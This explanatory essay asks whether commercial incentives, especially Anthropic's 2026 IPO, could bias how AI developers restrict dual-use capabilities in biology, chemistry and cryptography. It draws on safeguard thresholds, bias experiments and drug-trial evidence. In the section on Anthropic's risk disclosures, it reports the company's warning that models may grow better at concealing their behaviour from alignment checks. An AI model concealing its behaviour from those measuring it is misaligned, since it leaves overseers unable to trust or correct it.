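# Whether an AI developer's incentives, such as a pending IPO, can bias which scientific capabilities it releases

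## What does a developer decide when it restricts a scientific capability?

Companies that build large AI models sell access to them and choose what the models will do for customers. The choice is easy for most subjects but hard in parts of biology, chemistry and cryptography (the science of codes and ciphers), where help that speeds up a legitimate researcher could also speed up someone who means harm. A restriction decision is a developer's choice to withhold, limit or later reopen what a model will do in such a field. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, all make these decisions. They also have customers in the sciences and investors who expect a return, and Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Those interests might lead the companies to depart from their stated reasons when they make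 restriction decisions.

A scientific capability is something a model can do well enough to be useful to people working in a scientific field, such as planning an experiment, predicting how a molecule will behave or finding the gap in a proof. A model may be able to do something that its developer doesn't let anyone use it for, and most restriction decisions concern this access rather than the capability itself.

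Dual-use research is research whose methods or results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, a student might ask a model how to make a harmless laboratory strain of bacteria take up the gene for a protein that glows green, which school classes do as an exercise. Anyone who wanted to alter a dangerous microbe would also need to know how to put a gene into one, and the more advanced a question is, the harder it is to tell its purpose from its wording. Chemistry has the same difficulty, since much the same knowledge of reactions is used to make medicines, pesticides and poisons. In cryptography, researchers test a cipher by trying to break it, so a successful test is itself an attack. Such an attack may need only a computer, whereas a biologist or chemist still needs materials and practical skill to turn an answer into a product.

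*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis at Oxford, describes how AI researchers ordinarily publish their code and models with their papers so that others can check the work. Restricting a capability departs from this practice. The thesis uses the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's idea of a "knowledge-control regime", an arrangement that allocates rights, duties and restrictions over knowledge, as patents and military classification do. A company that limits its model's help in biology sets up a small regime of this kind and writes the rules itself. OpenAI did so in 2019 when it released its language model GPT-2 in stages, weaker versions first, out of concern about misuse. The staged release depended on coordination with other researchers, and Shevlane recounts how an undergraduate reproduced the model.

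### The forms a restriction takes

The bluntest restriction is to keep the whole model in-house. The student with the glowing bacteria then also loses the model's help with everything else. Outsiders may not even know the model exists, so they have little basis for judging the decision.

A developer can instead release the model, or some of its abilities, to selected users. This is called trusted access when the developer vets those users first. Someone then has to decide whether to require a university address, a biosafety licence, a signed statement of purpose or a contract. A university laboratory would probably qualify, but a student working alone probably would not. Large scientific customers are often both easy to vet and valuable to the business, so a list of users chosen for safety may look to outsiders much like one chosen for revenue.

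A classifier with a fallback leaves the model open to everyone but restricts individual requests. The classifier is a smaller AI system that flags requests that count as risky under its rules. The fallback, a less capable model, answers flagged requests in place of the strongest one. If the classifier flagged the student's question by mistake, she might never notice, because a weaker model can explain a school exercise well, but a professional with a hard problem would notice at once.

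A refusal gives the user no substantive answer. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests, or use a classifier to block them before the model replies. Because refusals are visible, outsiders can send a model harmless questions and count how many it refuses, which they can't do with a model that only the company can access.

The last form of restriction involves no user request. A developer's staff may discover something dangerous to publish, either on their own or by using the model, and the company may withhold it. If the finding were a weakness in a widely used cipher, the people who rely on that cipher would have a strong interest in knowing about it, and so would anyone who wanted to read their messages. Short of full publication, the company could tell the cipher's maintainers privately, or announce that the weakness exists without revealing how to exploit it.

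These forms of restriction cost the company different amounts. Keeping a model in-house forgoes all the revenue the model would have earned, while a fallback on a narrow set of topics may cost very little. For each form, the company also decides which topics it covers, whom it exempts, how long it lasts and what evidence would end it. The company can greatly change the effect of an announced policy by changing any of these.

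### False positives and missed cases

A safeguard that sorts requests can block a harmless request, which is a false positive, or let through a dangerous one, which is a missed case. Most classifiers give each request a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system flags it. The scores of harmless and dangerous requests overlap, because a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner may use the same words. For any given classifier, raising the threshold therefore tends to reduce false positives but add missed cases, and lowering it tends to do the opposite.

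In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million biology questions, of which 100 are dangerous. At a strict threshold, the classifier flags 95 of the dangerous questions and 2 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 20,000. At a looser threshold, it flags 80 of the dangerous questions and 0.2 per cent of the harmless ones, or about 2,000. The looser threshold flags about 18,000 fewer harmless questions but lets through 15 more dangerous ones. Even then, about 96 per cent of the flagged questions are harmless, because dangerous questions are so rare. A high share of false alarms therefore does not prove that a threshold is too strict.

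Whether the trade is a good one depends on how bad each mistake is. Let *F* be the cost of blocking a harmless request, *M* the cost of answering a dangerous one, and *p* the probability that a given request is dangerous. Blocking costs (1 − *p*) × *F* on average and answering costs *p* × *M*. Blocking is the better course when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a missed case is 999 times as harmful as a false positive, the developer should block any request with more than one chance in a thousand of being dangerous. If someone in the company gives the harm to blocked customers ten times as much weight, the threshold rises to about one in a hundred. Nobody can precisely measure the harm of a catastrophe that has not happened, so the company could easily defend either threshold.

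The formula also explains why a developer might send flagged requests to a weaker fallback model instead of refusing them. A harmless user loses less from a weaker answer than from no answer, so *F* shrinks and the developer can flag more requests. But a dangerous user also gets the weaker answer, so this approach is safe only to the extent that the fallback model doesn't help him.

A developer can sometimes reduce both kinds of mistake, blocking legitimate requests and allowing harmful ones, at the same time. A better classifier separates the two groups of requests more accurately, and trusted access adds information about the person asking that the wording of a question can't supply. Both take time and money. In the meantime, someone must still set a threshold for any safeguards, including the biology safeguards on Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Fable 5. Mistaken blocks are easier to notice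 because customers can complain the same day, while a harmful request that gets through may go undetected for months or forever.

### Going public

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public. In the United States, a company must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) unless an exemption applies. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that companies typically register on Form S-1. The main part of the form is the prospectus, which the company must deliver to everyone it offers the shares to. According to the SEC's *What is a Registration Statement?* (2024), a prospectus must clearly describe the company's operations, finances, management and risks, and must include audited accounts. Investors can sue over material misstatements in it, so it is a better source than a blog post on what a company thinks its interests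 are.

Federal law does not define the "quiet period" around a filing, but the SEC describes it as lasting at least from when a company files its registration statement until SEC staff declare the statement effective. During that time the company may still speak in public, within limits, but it must take care that nothing it says amounts to an unlawful offer of its shares.

A lock-up agreement stops insiders, including employees, from selling their shares for a set time after an IPO, usually 180 days according to the SEC. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of 10 November let staff, former staff, and directors and officers other than the founders sell up to a tenth of their locked-up shares from the first day of trading, under certain conditions. Additional locked-up shares could become available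 for sale 27, 48, 62 and 76 days after the date of the prospectus.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that the company has to balance the financial interests of its stockholders, the interests of the people whom its conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The cover does not specify how much weight each should get, so two boards could strike very different balances, and much depends on who has the authority to decide.

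The listings, and the plans for them, ran as follows.

- **1 June 2026.** Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1. The submission gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review.
- **June 2026.** SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company and the owner of the AI developer xAI, went public. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) puts the sum it raised at $75 billion, while Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, gives $85 billion.
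- **11 September 2026.** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out a listing in 2026 in the interview that Ma reports.
- **26 October 2026.** Anthropic (2026) filed its Form S-1 publicly, with the price and the number of shares still open.
- **19 November 2026.** Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange. The offering price was $83, according to Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, and CBS News reports that the company raised a record $81.3 billion.
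- **8 December 2026.** Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that OpenAI would go public when it judged the time right and that 2027 was the most likely year, as Lichtenberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*, reports.

Google DeepMind has no entry because it belongs to Alphabet, whose shares traded publicly throughout. It faced the ordinary pressures of a listed company but had no upcoming IPO, so it is a useful comparison with Anthropic. The two are not fully independent, since Google owned about 14 per cent of Anthropic on the day of the listing, according to Dina.

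### What counts as bias

A developer's restriction decisions are biased when they systematically depart from what its own stated criteria would imply, given the evidence it had at the time. A decision that turned out badly was therefore not necessarily biased. Bias can go in either direction. A company could loosen a biology safeguard too early because customers want it loosened, or keep one too long because caution looks good to regulators.

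Honest errors don't consistently favor the company's interests. Suppose that a company's criteria imply blocking at one chance in a thousand, and that its staff review the threshold in ten fields. If their estimates are poor, they will set it too high in some fields and too low in others, regardless of what the company earns in each. If they set it too high mainly in fields where the company has large customers, the pattern suggests bias, even if every reviewer sincerely believes each answer. Bad faith requires knowledge, as when an executive announces that a safeguard passed the company's test while knowing that it failed. Weighing the evidence more carefully would not prevent that deception.

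This definition lets outsiders judge a company by its own criteria without having to agree with it about how dangerous biology questions are. But criteria such as "acceptable risk" may be too vague to yield any one decision. A company can also rewrite its criteria and then follow the new ones, in which case a comparison with the current text would find no departure. The date of each revision and the reason for it are therefore also evidence.

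A single decision seldom shows whether a company acted on its stated reason or its interests, because both can favour the same course. Altman gave safety as his reason for postponing OpenAI's listing, and said that the company had to stay free to choose courses "not obviously in the interest of our business". But Ma also recalls that in June the *New York Times* had reported that OpenAI was leaning towards a delay, and that a top consideration was SpaceX's offering, after which SpaceX's shares rose and then tumbled. Both reasons may have been real, and the postponement would have looked the same with either one alone. Separating them requires cases in which a company's criteria call for one decision and its interests favour another.

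## How can incentives bias a decision made in good faith?

When a developer sets the threshold for blocking requests, most of the harm from blocking too much or too little falls on other people. If a safeguard delays a biologist's work on a treatment, the developer loses some revenue, but patients lose more. If the model helps a poisoner, the developer loses some reputation and may face a lawsuit, while the victims lose far more. A company that weighed only its own losses would often choose a different threshold from the one that is best for everyone.

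### Private and social thresholds

The rule that weighs a false positive against a missed case also gives a threshold for society as a whole, if it counts everyone's gains and losses. Let *B* be the benefit of answering a harmless request and *H* the harm of answering a dangerous one. Society should then block a request that is dangerous with probability *p* when

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*).

Medicine has long used thresholds of this kind. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two for the probability that a patient has a disease. A physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat at once above the higher one, and order a test in between. In the middle range, a developer can similarly ask who the user is before answering.

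Now suppose that the developer bears only a share *a* of the harm and captures only a share *b* of the benefit. If it considers nothing else, it blocks when

*p* > *bB* / (*bB* + *aH*).

The table sets *B* at 1 and *H* at 10,000, so a dangerous answer does 10,000 times as much harm as a harmless answer does good.

| Who decides | Share of harm, *a* | Share of benefit, *b* | Blocks when *p* is above | Compared with society's threshold |
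|---|---|---|---|---|
| Society | 1 | 1 | about 0.0001 | – |
| Developer, profitable field | 0.1 | 0.5 | about 0.0005 | five times too loose |
| Developer, unprofitable field | 0.1 | 0.02 | about 0.00002 | five times too strict |

A request in the profitable field might have a danger of 0.0003. Answering it would bring society a benefit of about 1 and an expected harm of 3, but the developer answers because it would gain about 0.5 and expects to lose 0.3. In the unprofitable field, the developer blocks a request with a danger of 0.00005 because it would gain 0.02 and expects to lose 0.05, even though answering would bring society a benefit of 1 and an expected harm of only 0.5.

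When *H* is much larger than *B*, the developer's threshold is roughly *b*/*a* times society's. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm and captures a tenth of the benefit would choose almost exactly the right threshold, even though it ignores nine-tenths of both. The error comes from the difference between the two shares. These shares vary from field to field, so the same company can be too loose in one science and too strict in another without any change in its character or policy.

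The low value of *b* in the table is plausible. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American non-farm businesses captured about 2.2 per cent of the total surplus from their innovations after the Second World War, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004). The share varies greatly by industry. Drug companies may keep a large part of the gains because they have well-defined products and strong patents, while improvements in weather forecasting rest on public knowledge and mostly reach users as lower prices. An AI developer selling to drug companies could presumably charge more for a given benefit than one whose model helps academics with basic biology. Nordhaus also estimated that innovators capture about 7 per cent of the surplus at first, and that this advantage shrinks by about 20 per cent a year. If AI follows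 the same pattern, a new capability is worth most to its developer before rivals can match it, when the least is known about its dangers.

Few companies are as selfish as the formula assumes. If the developer in the profitable field gives equal weight to society's interests and its own, its effective share of the benefit becomes 0.75, halfway between 0.5 and 1, and its share of the harm becomes 0.55. Its threshold is then about 1.4 times society's instead of five times. The same weighting leaves the developer in the unprofitable field only about 7 per cent too strict. A moderate concern for other people removes most of the error if the company estimates *p* and *H* correctly.

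### How a preference enters an estimate

An executive who knowingly applied the private formula while telling the public that the company weighed everyone's interests would be acting in bad faith. But honest staff could reach much the same threshold, because they have to estimate *p* and *H* from poor evidence.

Suppose the evidence about some class of virology questions is compatible with any danger between 0.00003 and 0.0003. Society's threshold of 0.0001 lies inside that range, so a reviewer who leans towards the low end will allow the questions and one who leans towards the high end will block them, and both estimates will fit the evidence. The harm, *H*, is at least as uncertain. If it could be anything from 1,000 to 100,000, the right threshold could be anything from about 0.001 to about 0.00001, and a fivefold bias would be hard to notice within that hundredfold range.

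The choice of test leaves just as much room for bias. To find out whether a model helps people make a pathogen, a developer could give the model a written exam, or it could give novices laboratory tasks and compare those who have the model with those who don't. The exam is cheap but may overstate the danger, since people can know a procedure and still fail to carry it out. The laboratory study is more realistic, but with few participants it could easily miss a real effect. A team could defend either choice, and it may find the arguments more convincing for the test it expects to give the result it wants.

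Incentives can also affect when staff stop testing. Suppose an inadequate safeguard has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. A team that hopes to release the model looks for a flaw in the test after each failure, finds one, and runs the test again. If it allows up to four runs and stops at the first pass, the inadequate safeguard will pass 59 per cent of the time. A team that hopes to keep a restriction can make the opposite mistake by repeating the test after every pass. A good safeguard with an 80 per cent chance of passing each time would pass all four runs only 41 per cent of the time. Every rerun may have a good reason, since most tests have flaws, but looking for flaws only after unwelcome results biases the outcome.

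Moore and Loewenstein (2004), in *Self-Interest, Automaticity, and the Psychology of Conflict of Interest*, explain this uneven scrutiny with two questions from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. People ask "Can I believe it?" about things they want to believe, and the much harder question "Must I believe it?" about things they don't want to believe. Moore and Loewenstein argue that self-interest influences judgment automatically and often unconsciously, whereas professional duty usually takes deliberate thought. They cite experiments in which people with more on their minds were worse at overriding a first impulse. The same effect would make a safety review especially vulnerable in the last days before a launch. However, one of those experiments had people choose between cake and fruit salad while memorising a number, so it is weak evidence about safety reviews.

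Who attends a meeting affects which considerations come up. A product manager can name the customers whose work a biology safeguard interrupted that week, while no one can identify the victims of an attack that hasn't happened. A meeting of mostly biosecurity specialists would have the opposite slant, with many vivid accounts of possible attacks and few of abandoned experiments.

### Experiments on self-serving judgment

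The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their co-authors studied this kind of bias using a mock lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two participants played the plaintiff and the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony drawn from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read it. Before negotiating, each predicted what a judge who saw the same material had awarded. Participants received a bonus for an accurate prediction, so skewing it in their own favour could only cost them money. They then had 30 minutes to settle, and paid legal fees for every five minutes that passed without a settlement. If they never agreed, the judge's award of $30,560 applied.

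*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs in the early experiments predicted awards almost twice as large as defendants did. Pairs whose predictions were far apart were also much more likely to end up in a costly dispute.

A later version tested whether the role itself caused the disagreement. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the researchers told some participants their side before they read the case file, and told others only after they had read it and made their predictions. Both groups had the same stake in the negotiation, but only the first read the testimony as plaintiffs or defendants, and its members settled less often. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) conclude from this line of work, in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, that the bias comes from selective evaluation of information. This suggests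 that a developer's reviewers may assess a danger differently if they already know what a restriction would cost the company.

The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Settlements again fell when participants knew their roles first, but by much less than in the original study. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well competing hypotheses fit the data, shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still judged the replication successful, and found that participants' uneven weighing of legal arguments accounted for the whole effect of knowing their roles. Engel and Glockner (2012), in *Role Induced Bias in Court*, likewise found that people distort information in favour of the option they prefer, mainly by playing down the evidence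 against it, and don't correct for this.

Warning people about the bias did not help. When Babcock and Loewenstein told participants about it, they expected their opponents to show it but seemed to think themselves immune. Asking people to write down the weaknesses of their own case worked much better. When Babcock and colleagues tried this with 49 pairs of MBA students, the share of pairs that failed to settle fell from 35 per cent to 4 per cent, and the average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from about $21,800 to about $4,700. However, the instructions told participants that people in their position tend to be too optimistic, so some may simply have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

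Participants in these experiments were advocates with something to win, whereas the staff who review a model's dangers are closer to judges employed by one of the parties. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied people in that position. They gave 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half were asked to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. After nine auditors had withdrawn their answers, those who imagined working for the company had approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor. The auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that had just collapsed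 in scandal, and they had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". However, the cases were hypothetical, and when the auditors put their own values on the disputed items, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

In the second experiment, Moore and colleagues paid people to be accurate. They divided 112 members of the public into groups of four, each with a buyer and a seller of a fictional company and an agent advising each side. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenter a valuation that the clients never saw. Agents earned an extra $3 if their figure came within $3 million of the valuation by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

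The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but their valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a third experiment, agents could bet, for a larger bonus, that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors'. About 57 per cent took the bet, but only 25 per cent of all agents were that close.

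The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly with how the researchers paid them. Some agents received a flat fee, some received a payment that rose with their client's profit, and some could hope for future business, but all three groups leaned towards their clients. Each group had only about 19 agents, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of money. But agents on a flat fee favoured their clients even though they gained nothing by it. Similarly, a developer's safety reviewers might lean towards the colleagues they work for even if they had fixed salaries and no shares. If those colleagues ran a safety team that would be held responsible for any disaster, the reviewers might lean towards keeping restrictions.

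### When the maker of a drug pays for the trial

Laboratory experiments with bonuses of a few dollars can't show how much bias remains in an industry with professional standards, expert reviewers and billions of dollars at stake. Drug trials are a better test, because companies often pay for studies of their own products. But simply comparing company-funded trials with independent ones could mislead, because a company may choose to fund trials of its best drugs.

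Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials that tested the same pair of drugs under different funders. For example, Wyeth made the antidepressant Effexor, and Eli Lilly made its rival Prozac. Effexor did better than Prozac in twelve of the fourteen trials that only Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. All of these trials were double-blind, so neither the patients nor the doctors assessing them knew who was taking which drug.

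Across 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49 per cent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Sponsorship added 0.17 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the results spread) to an average advantage of 0.35 over the weakest alternative in the trial. A sponsored drug was also 73 per cent more likely to be the most effective in its trial. The sponsorship effect was about 15 per cent smaller when Oostrom left out trials from before the drug's approval, so lucky early results do not explain most of it.

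She then looked for where the bias entered. Sponsored and unsponsored trials of the same drugs were similar in dosage, length, number of patients and severity of illness, and adjusting for such features hardly changed the result. Publication mattered much more, because good results for a sponsored drug were more likely to be published than bad ones, while for unsponsored drugs the link between results and publication was weak. Publication could account for between about half and nine-tenths of the effect, depending on how many unpublished trials she assumed to exist, though these estimates are very imprecise. The sponsorship effect also shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. Other norms of openness were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline.

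Sponsors also tended to test their drugs against weaker competitors, an advantage that Oostrom's main estimate leaves out. Such a trial makes a drug look better than it should, even if every measurement in it is accurate.

When an AI developer tests its own model, sees every result and decides which to publish, it is in much the same position as Wyeth. But a drug company always wants its drug to look effective, whereas a developer may want its model to look dangerous in one field and safe in another. Unpublished results also mislead only the people who can't see them. Selective reporting can therefore bias the developer's own decision only if it happens inside the company as well, for instance if a team sends its managers the three tests that worked and not the two that didn't. Oostrom's data can't show whether the people who left trials unpublished knew that they were misleading anyone.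 The evidence that people can be biased and sincere at once comes from the laboratory experiments.

### Reputation, liability and repeated dealings

The counterargument is that a company has its own reasons to decide well. If a court makes it pay for harm its model causes, its share of the harm, *a*, rises towards 1. Reputation also raises *a*, since customers in every field might leave a developer whose model had helped to cause a disaster in one. Repeated dealings raise *b*, because a laboratory that keeps meeting false positives can take its business to a rival. If the company bore all the harm and captured all the benefit, its threshold would be the same as society's. It would also have a strong reason to look for bias in its staff's estimates, because that bias would cost it money.

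The argument is strong for harms that are common, moderate in size and easy to trace. If a model's faulty instructions ruined batches of a chemical, customers would notice within weeks and complain, and the developer could tell from the complaints whether a change had helped. Reputation can even give a company reason to be stricter than society would want. A newspaper story about a model that answered an alarming but harmless question might harm the company more than the answer harmed anyone else, in which case *a* is greater than 1.

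When harms are rare, a company gets almost no evidence of whether its threshold for releasing a capability is too loose. Suppose one company sets the right threshold, which leaves a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and another sets a looser one, which leaves a 0.5 per cent chance. The first has about a 99 per cent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the second about 95 per cent. Customers and investors can hardly tell the two apart by their records, so they can't reward the more careful company. The other company's staff may take their clean record as proof that they were right. Harm is also hard to trace to a model, because an attacker who used one probably also used textbooks and other models. By the time a court had decided how much each contributed, the people who set the threshold might have left.

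Repeated dealings also have the weakness of involving only the company and its customers, when the victims of a missed case may never have been customers. In the second experiment of Moore and colleagues, agents who hoped for future business suggested changes to their client's valuation 83 per cent of the time, and two-thirds of those changes pushed the figure further in the client's favour. The numbers are small, but the agents were trying to please the client, who could hire them again.

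The accounting firm Arthur Andersen lost a reputation that was worth the whole business. Moore and Loewenstein recount that its founder once refused to approve a large client's inflated profits, saying he wouldn't do it for all the money in Chicago. Over the following decades, the firm's salesmen gained influence, its internal ethics group lost influence, and new recruits learned to think of themselves as their clients' business partners. The firm shut down after its client Enron collapsed and it was convicted of obstructing justice, a conviction the Supreme Court later overturned. Moore and Loewenstein argue that such lapses usually begin with small decisions in ambiguous cases, and that people then carry on because stopping would mean admitting the earlier decisions were wrong. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the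 term "moral seduction theory" for their account of why professionals fail to notice how far they have gone. Arthur Andersen's collapse shows that having a great deal to lose doesn't always keep a company honest, even when it sells little except its good name. A single case can't show how often reputation fails, because companies that it keeps honest don't make the news.

Reputation and liability are a weaker safeguard against very large harms, because a company can't lose more than everything it has. If it is worth $1 trillion and a catastrophe does $10 trillion of damage, it bears at most a tenth of the harm, however strict the courts or angry its customers. A company guided only by its own interests will be too willing to release a capability whenever its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the benefit. If it captures half the benefit, its share of the harm is certain to be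 smaller once the damage exceeds twice the company's value; if it captures 2 per cent, the damage would have to exceed fifty times its value. The safeguard is therefore weakest in fields that combine high profits with the possibility of very large disasters. Biology may be one of them, if drug companies pay well for a model that could also help someone start a pandemic.

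## What does a pending IPO add?

A developer with no plans to list would still want customers and fear lawsuits. A pending IPO adds a date on which investors decide what the company is worth, and on which the company and some of its owners sell shares at that price. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) names existing stockholders as sellers alongside the company. The offering raised $81.3 billion, so a 1 per cent change in the price would have changed the proceeds by about $0.8 billion, more than four days of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A small change in investors' opinion in the months before pricing is therefore worth a great deal of money, and restricting a scientific capability could change that opinion in either direction.

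### Pressures towards release

Investors in a fast-growing company pay mostly for revenue it has yet to earn, so they watch its growth closely. Anthropic's growth slowed just before the listing. Its revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion in the second and $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That was growth of about 47 per cent over the quarter, down from about 144 per cent in the previous one. Anthropic also went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It mainly blamed $5 billion of computing power bought on expensive short-term contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching donations, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

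The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimates from prediction markets that news of the slower growth cut Anthropic's value by about 4 per cent, and that the drop would have been larger if traders hadn't already known the company had been through a difficult period. For a company worth $1 trillion, 4 per cent is $40 billion, more than twice its revenue for the quarter. Seeing the valuation move that much gives executives a strong reason not to annoy customers.

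Anthropic's existing customers mattered most. Its net revenue retention was about 900 per cent, according to Rijo, so customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. More than 11,900 customers had each paid at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, and about 250 had paid more than $10 million. If a safeguard blocks work that such a customer was about to expand, the developer loses growth as well as current sales.

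Those customers could also leave. *The big takeaways and big questions from Anthropic's S-1* (Kahn, 2026) points out that they can easily switch to a competing model, while Anthropic has locked in most of its computing costs. It also cites reporting that OpenAI was winning business by charging less. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Like a price rise, a restriction that a rival doesn't share gives the customers it affects a reason to leave.

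The pressure from spending commitments will last longest. Anthropic had promised to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Spread evenly, that is about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of the company's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn notes that the company can cancel some commitments, but the rest fall due whether or not a new model is ready to bring in revenue.

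However, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz. It would have been under far more pressure to please investors if it had needed the IPO to pay its bills.

Employees' shares also give them a stake in the price. The lock-up terms let many of them sell some shares on the first day of trading, so the opening price mattered to them. Staff who planned to donate the money had the same interest, because a higher price would give them more to donate, so even a reviewer who doesn't want the money for themselves can have a conflict of interest.

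### Pressures towards restriction

Before its IPO is priced, a company has an unusually strong reason to fear a public incident. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that Anthropic's value might exceed $1 trillion. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and restricting one science costs it 0.2 per cent of its revenue. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, two months of the restriction would cost about $23 million. An incident that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost its owners $200 billion, so the restriction would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of such an incident by about one in 9,000.

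The calculation changes if investors expect the restriction to last. If they value the company in proportion to its revenue, a permanent 0.2 per cent loss of revenue takes $2 billion off its value, and the restriction has to lower the chance of an incident by one in a hundred to break even. How investors interpret a restriction can matter far more than the fees lost while it is in force. A company about to list has a reason to restrict small fields, to describe the restrictions as temporary, and to be more lenient in any field that investors expect to drive growth.

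An incident affects the offering price only if it becomes public before pricing. A journalist who gets a model to give alarming instructions can publish the next day, whereas someone who uses a model to prepare an attack may take years. An approaching IPO therefore makes a company more careful to avoid immediate embarrassment than to prevent a disaster years later. The company might block harmless questions that sound frightening but do little about a technique that only a specialist would recognise as dangerous.

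Securities law also discourages a company from changing its safeguards while an IPO is pending, whether they are strict or loose. Investors who sue over a material misstatement in a prospectus don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, whereas for most later statements they must show intent or recklessness. A company that has described its safeguards to investors must correct the description if it makes an important change before the sale. These rules also discourage the company from promising a restriction that it may later want to lift.

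Caution can attract customers and investors too. A bank or hospital may prefer a supplier with a reputation for being careful, and an investor may pay more for a company that seems less likely to provoke a lawsuit or a ban.

| Pressure | Usual direction | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Growth figures | Release | Continues with each quarter's results, but no longer sets the price of one huge sale |
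| Spending commitments | Release | Continues for up to two decades |
| Customers lost to rivals | Release | Continues, as it would without a listing |
| Employees' shares | Release, or restriction if staff fear an incident | Strongest until the lock-up ends, then continues more weakly |
| Fear of an incident before pricing | Restriction | Ends at pricing, though an incident still hurts the share price |
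| Liability for the prospectus | No change of policy | Mostly ends with the offering, apart from lawsuits over it |
| Caution as a selling point | Restriction | Continues |

Only two pressures arise mainly in the months before a listing: fear of an incident before the shares are priced, and the special liability for the prospectus. Neither encourages release. The main pressures to release exist before and after an IPO, though the approaching sale temporarily strengthens them. Google DeepMind faces them as part of Alphabet, which is publicly traded, and OpenAI faces them as a private company. Sam Altman thought OpenAI would be ill-advised to list in 2026, but the company still had to compete with Anthropic for customers while private.

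### What Anthropic told investors about danger

Anthropic devoted about 94 of the roughly 300 pages of its first filing to risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It wrote that criminals had already used AI in major cyberattacks and that misuse in other fields, including biology, could do even greater harm. It also told investors that it might become less able to measure whether its models are aligned, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend, as the models get better at concealing their behaviour.

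One of Anthropic's warnings was that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic was in effect telling shareholders that much of the cost of the worst outcomes would fall on other people, because neither the company nor its insurers could pay for all of it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus for the public.

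The amendment of 2 November added a warning about Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's published rules for assessing a model's risks and guiding its development and release. Rijo quotes the company as telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Meeting the definition would trigger extra safety rules, which could cost money or take time. But an investor could also read the warning as a sign that Anthropic's models were about to speed up the company's own research.

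Anthropic also warned investors that a dispute with the American government could seriously damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or give up buying its products. The company had refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic nevertheless took the dispute to court and was still fighting it when it filed for its IPO. The refusal did not concern science, but it shows that preparing to list did not make Anthropic abandon every restriction that threatened its sales.

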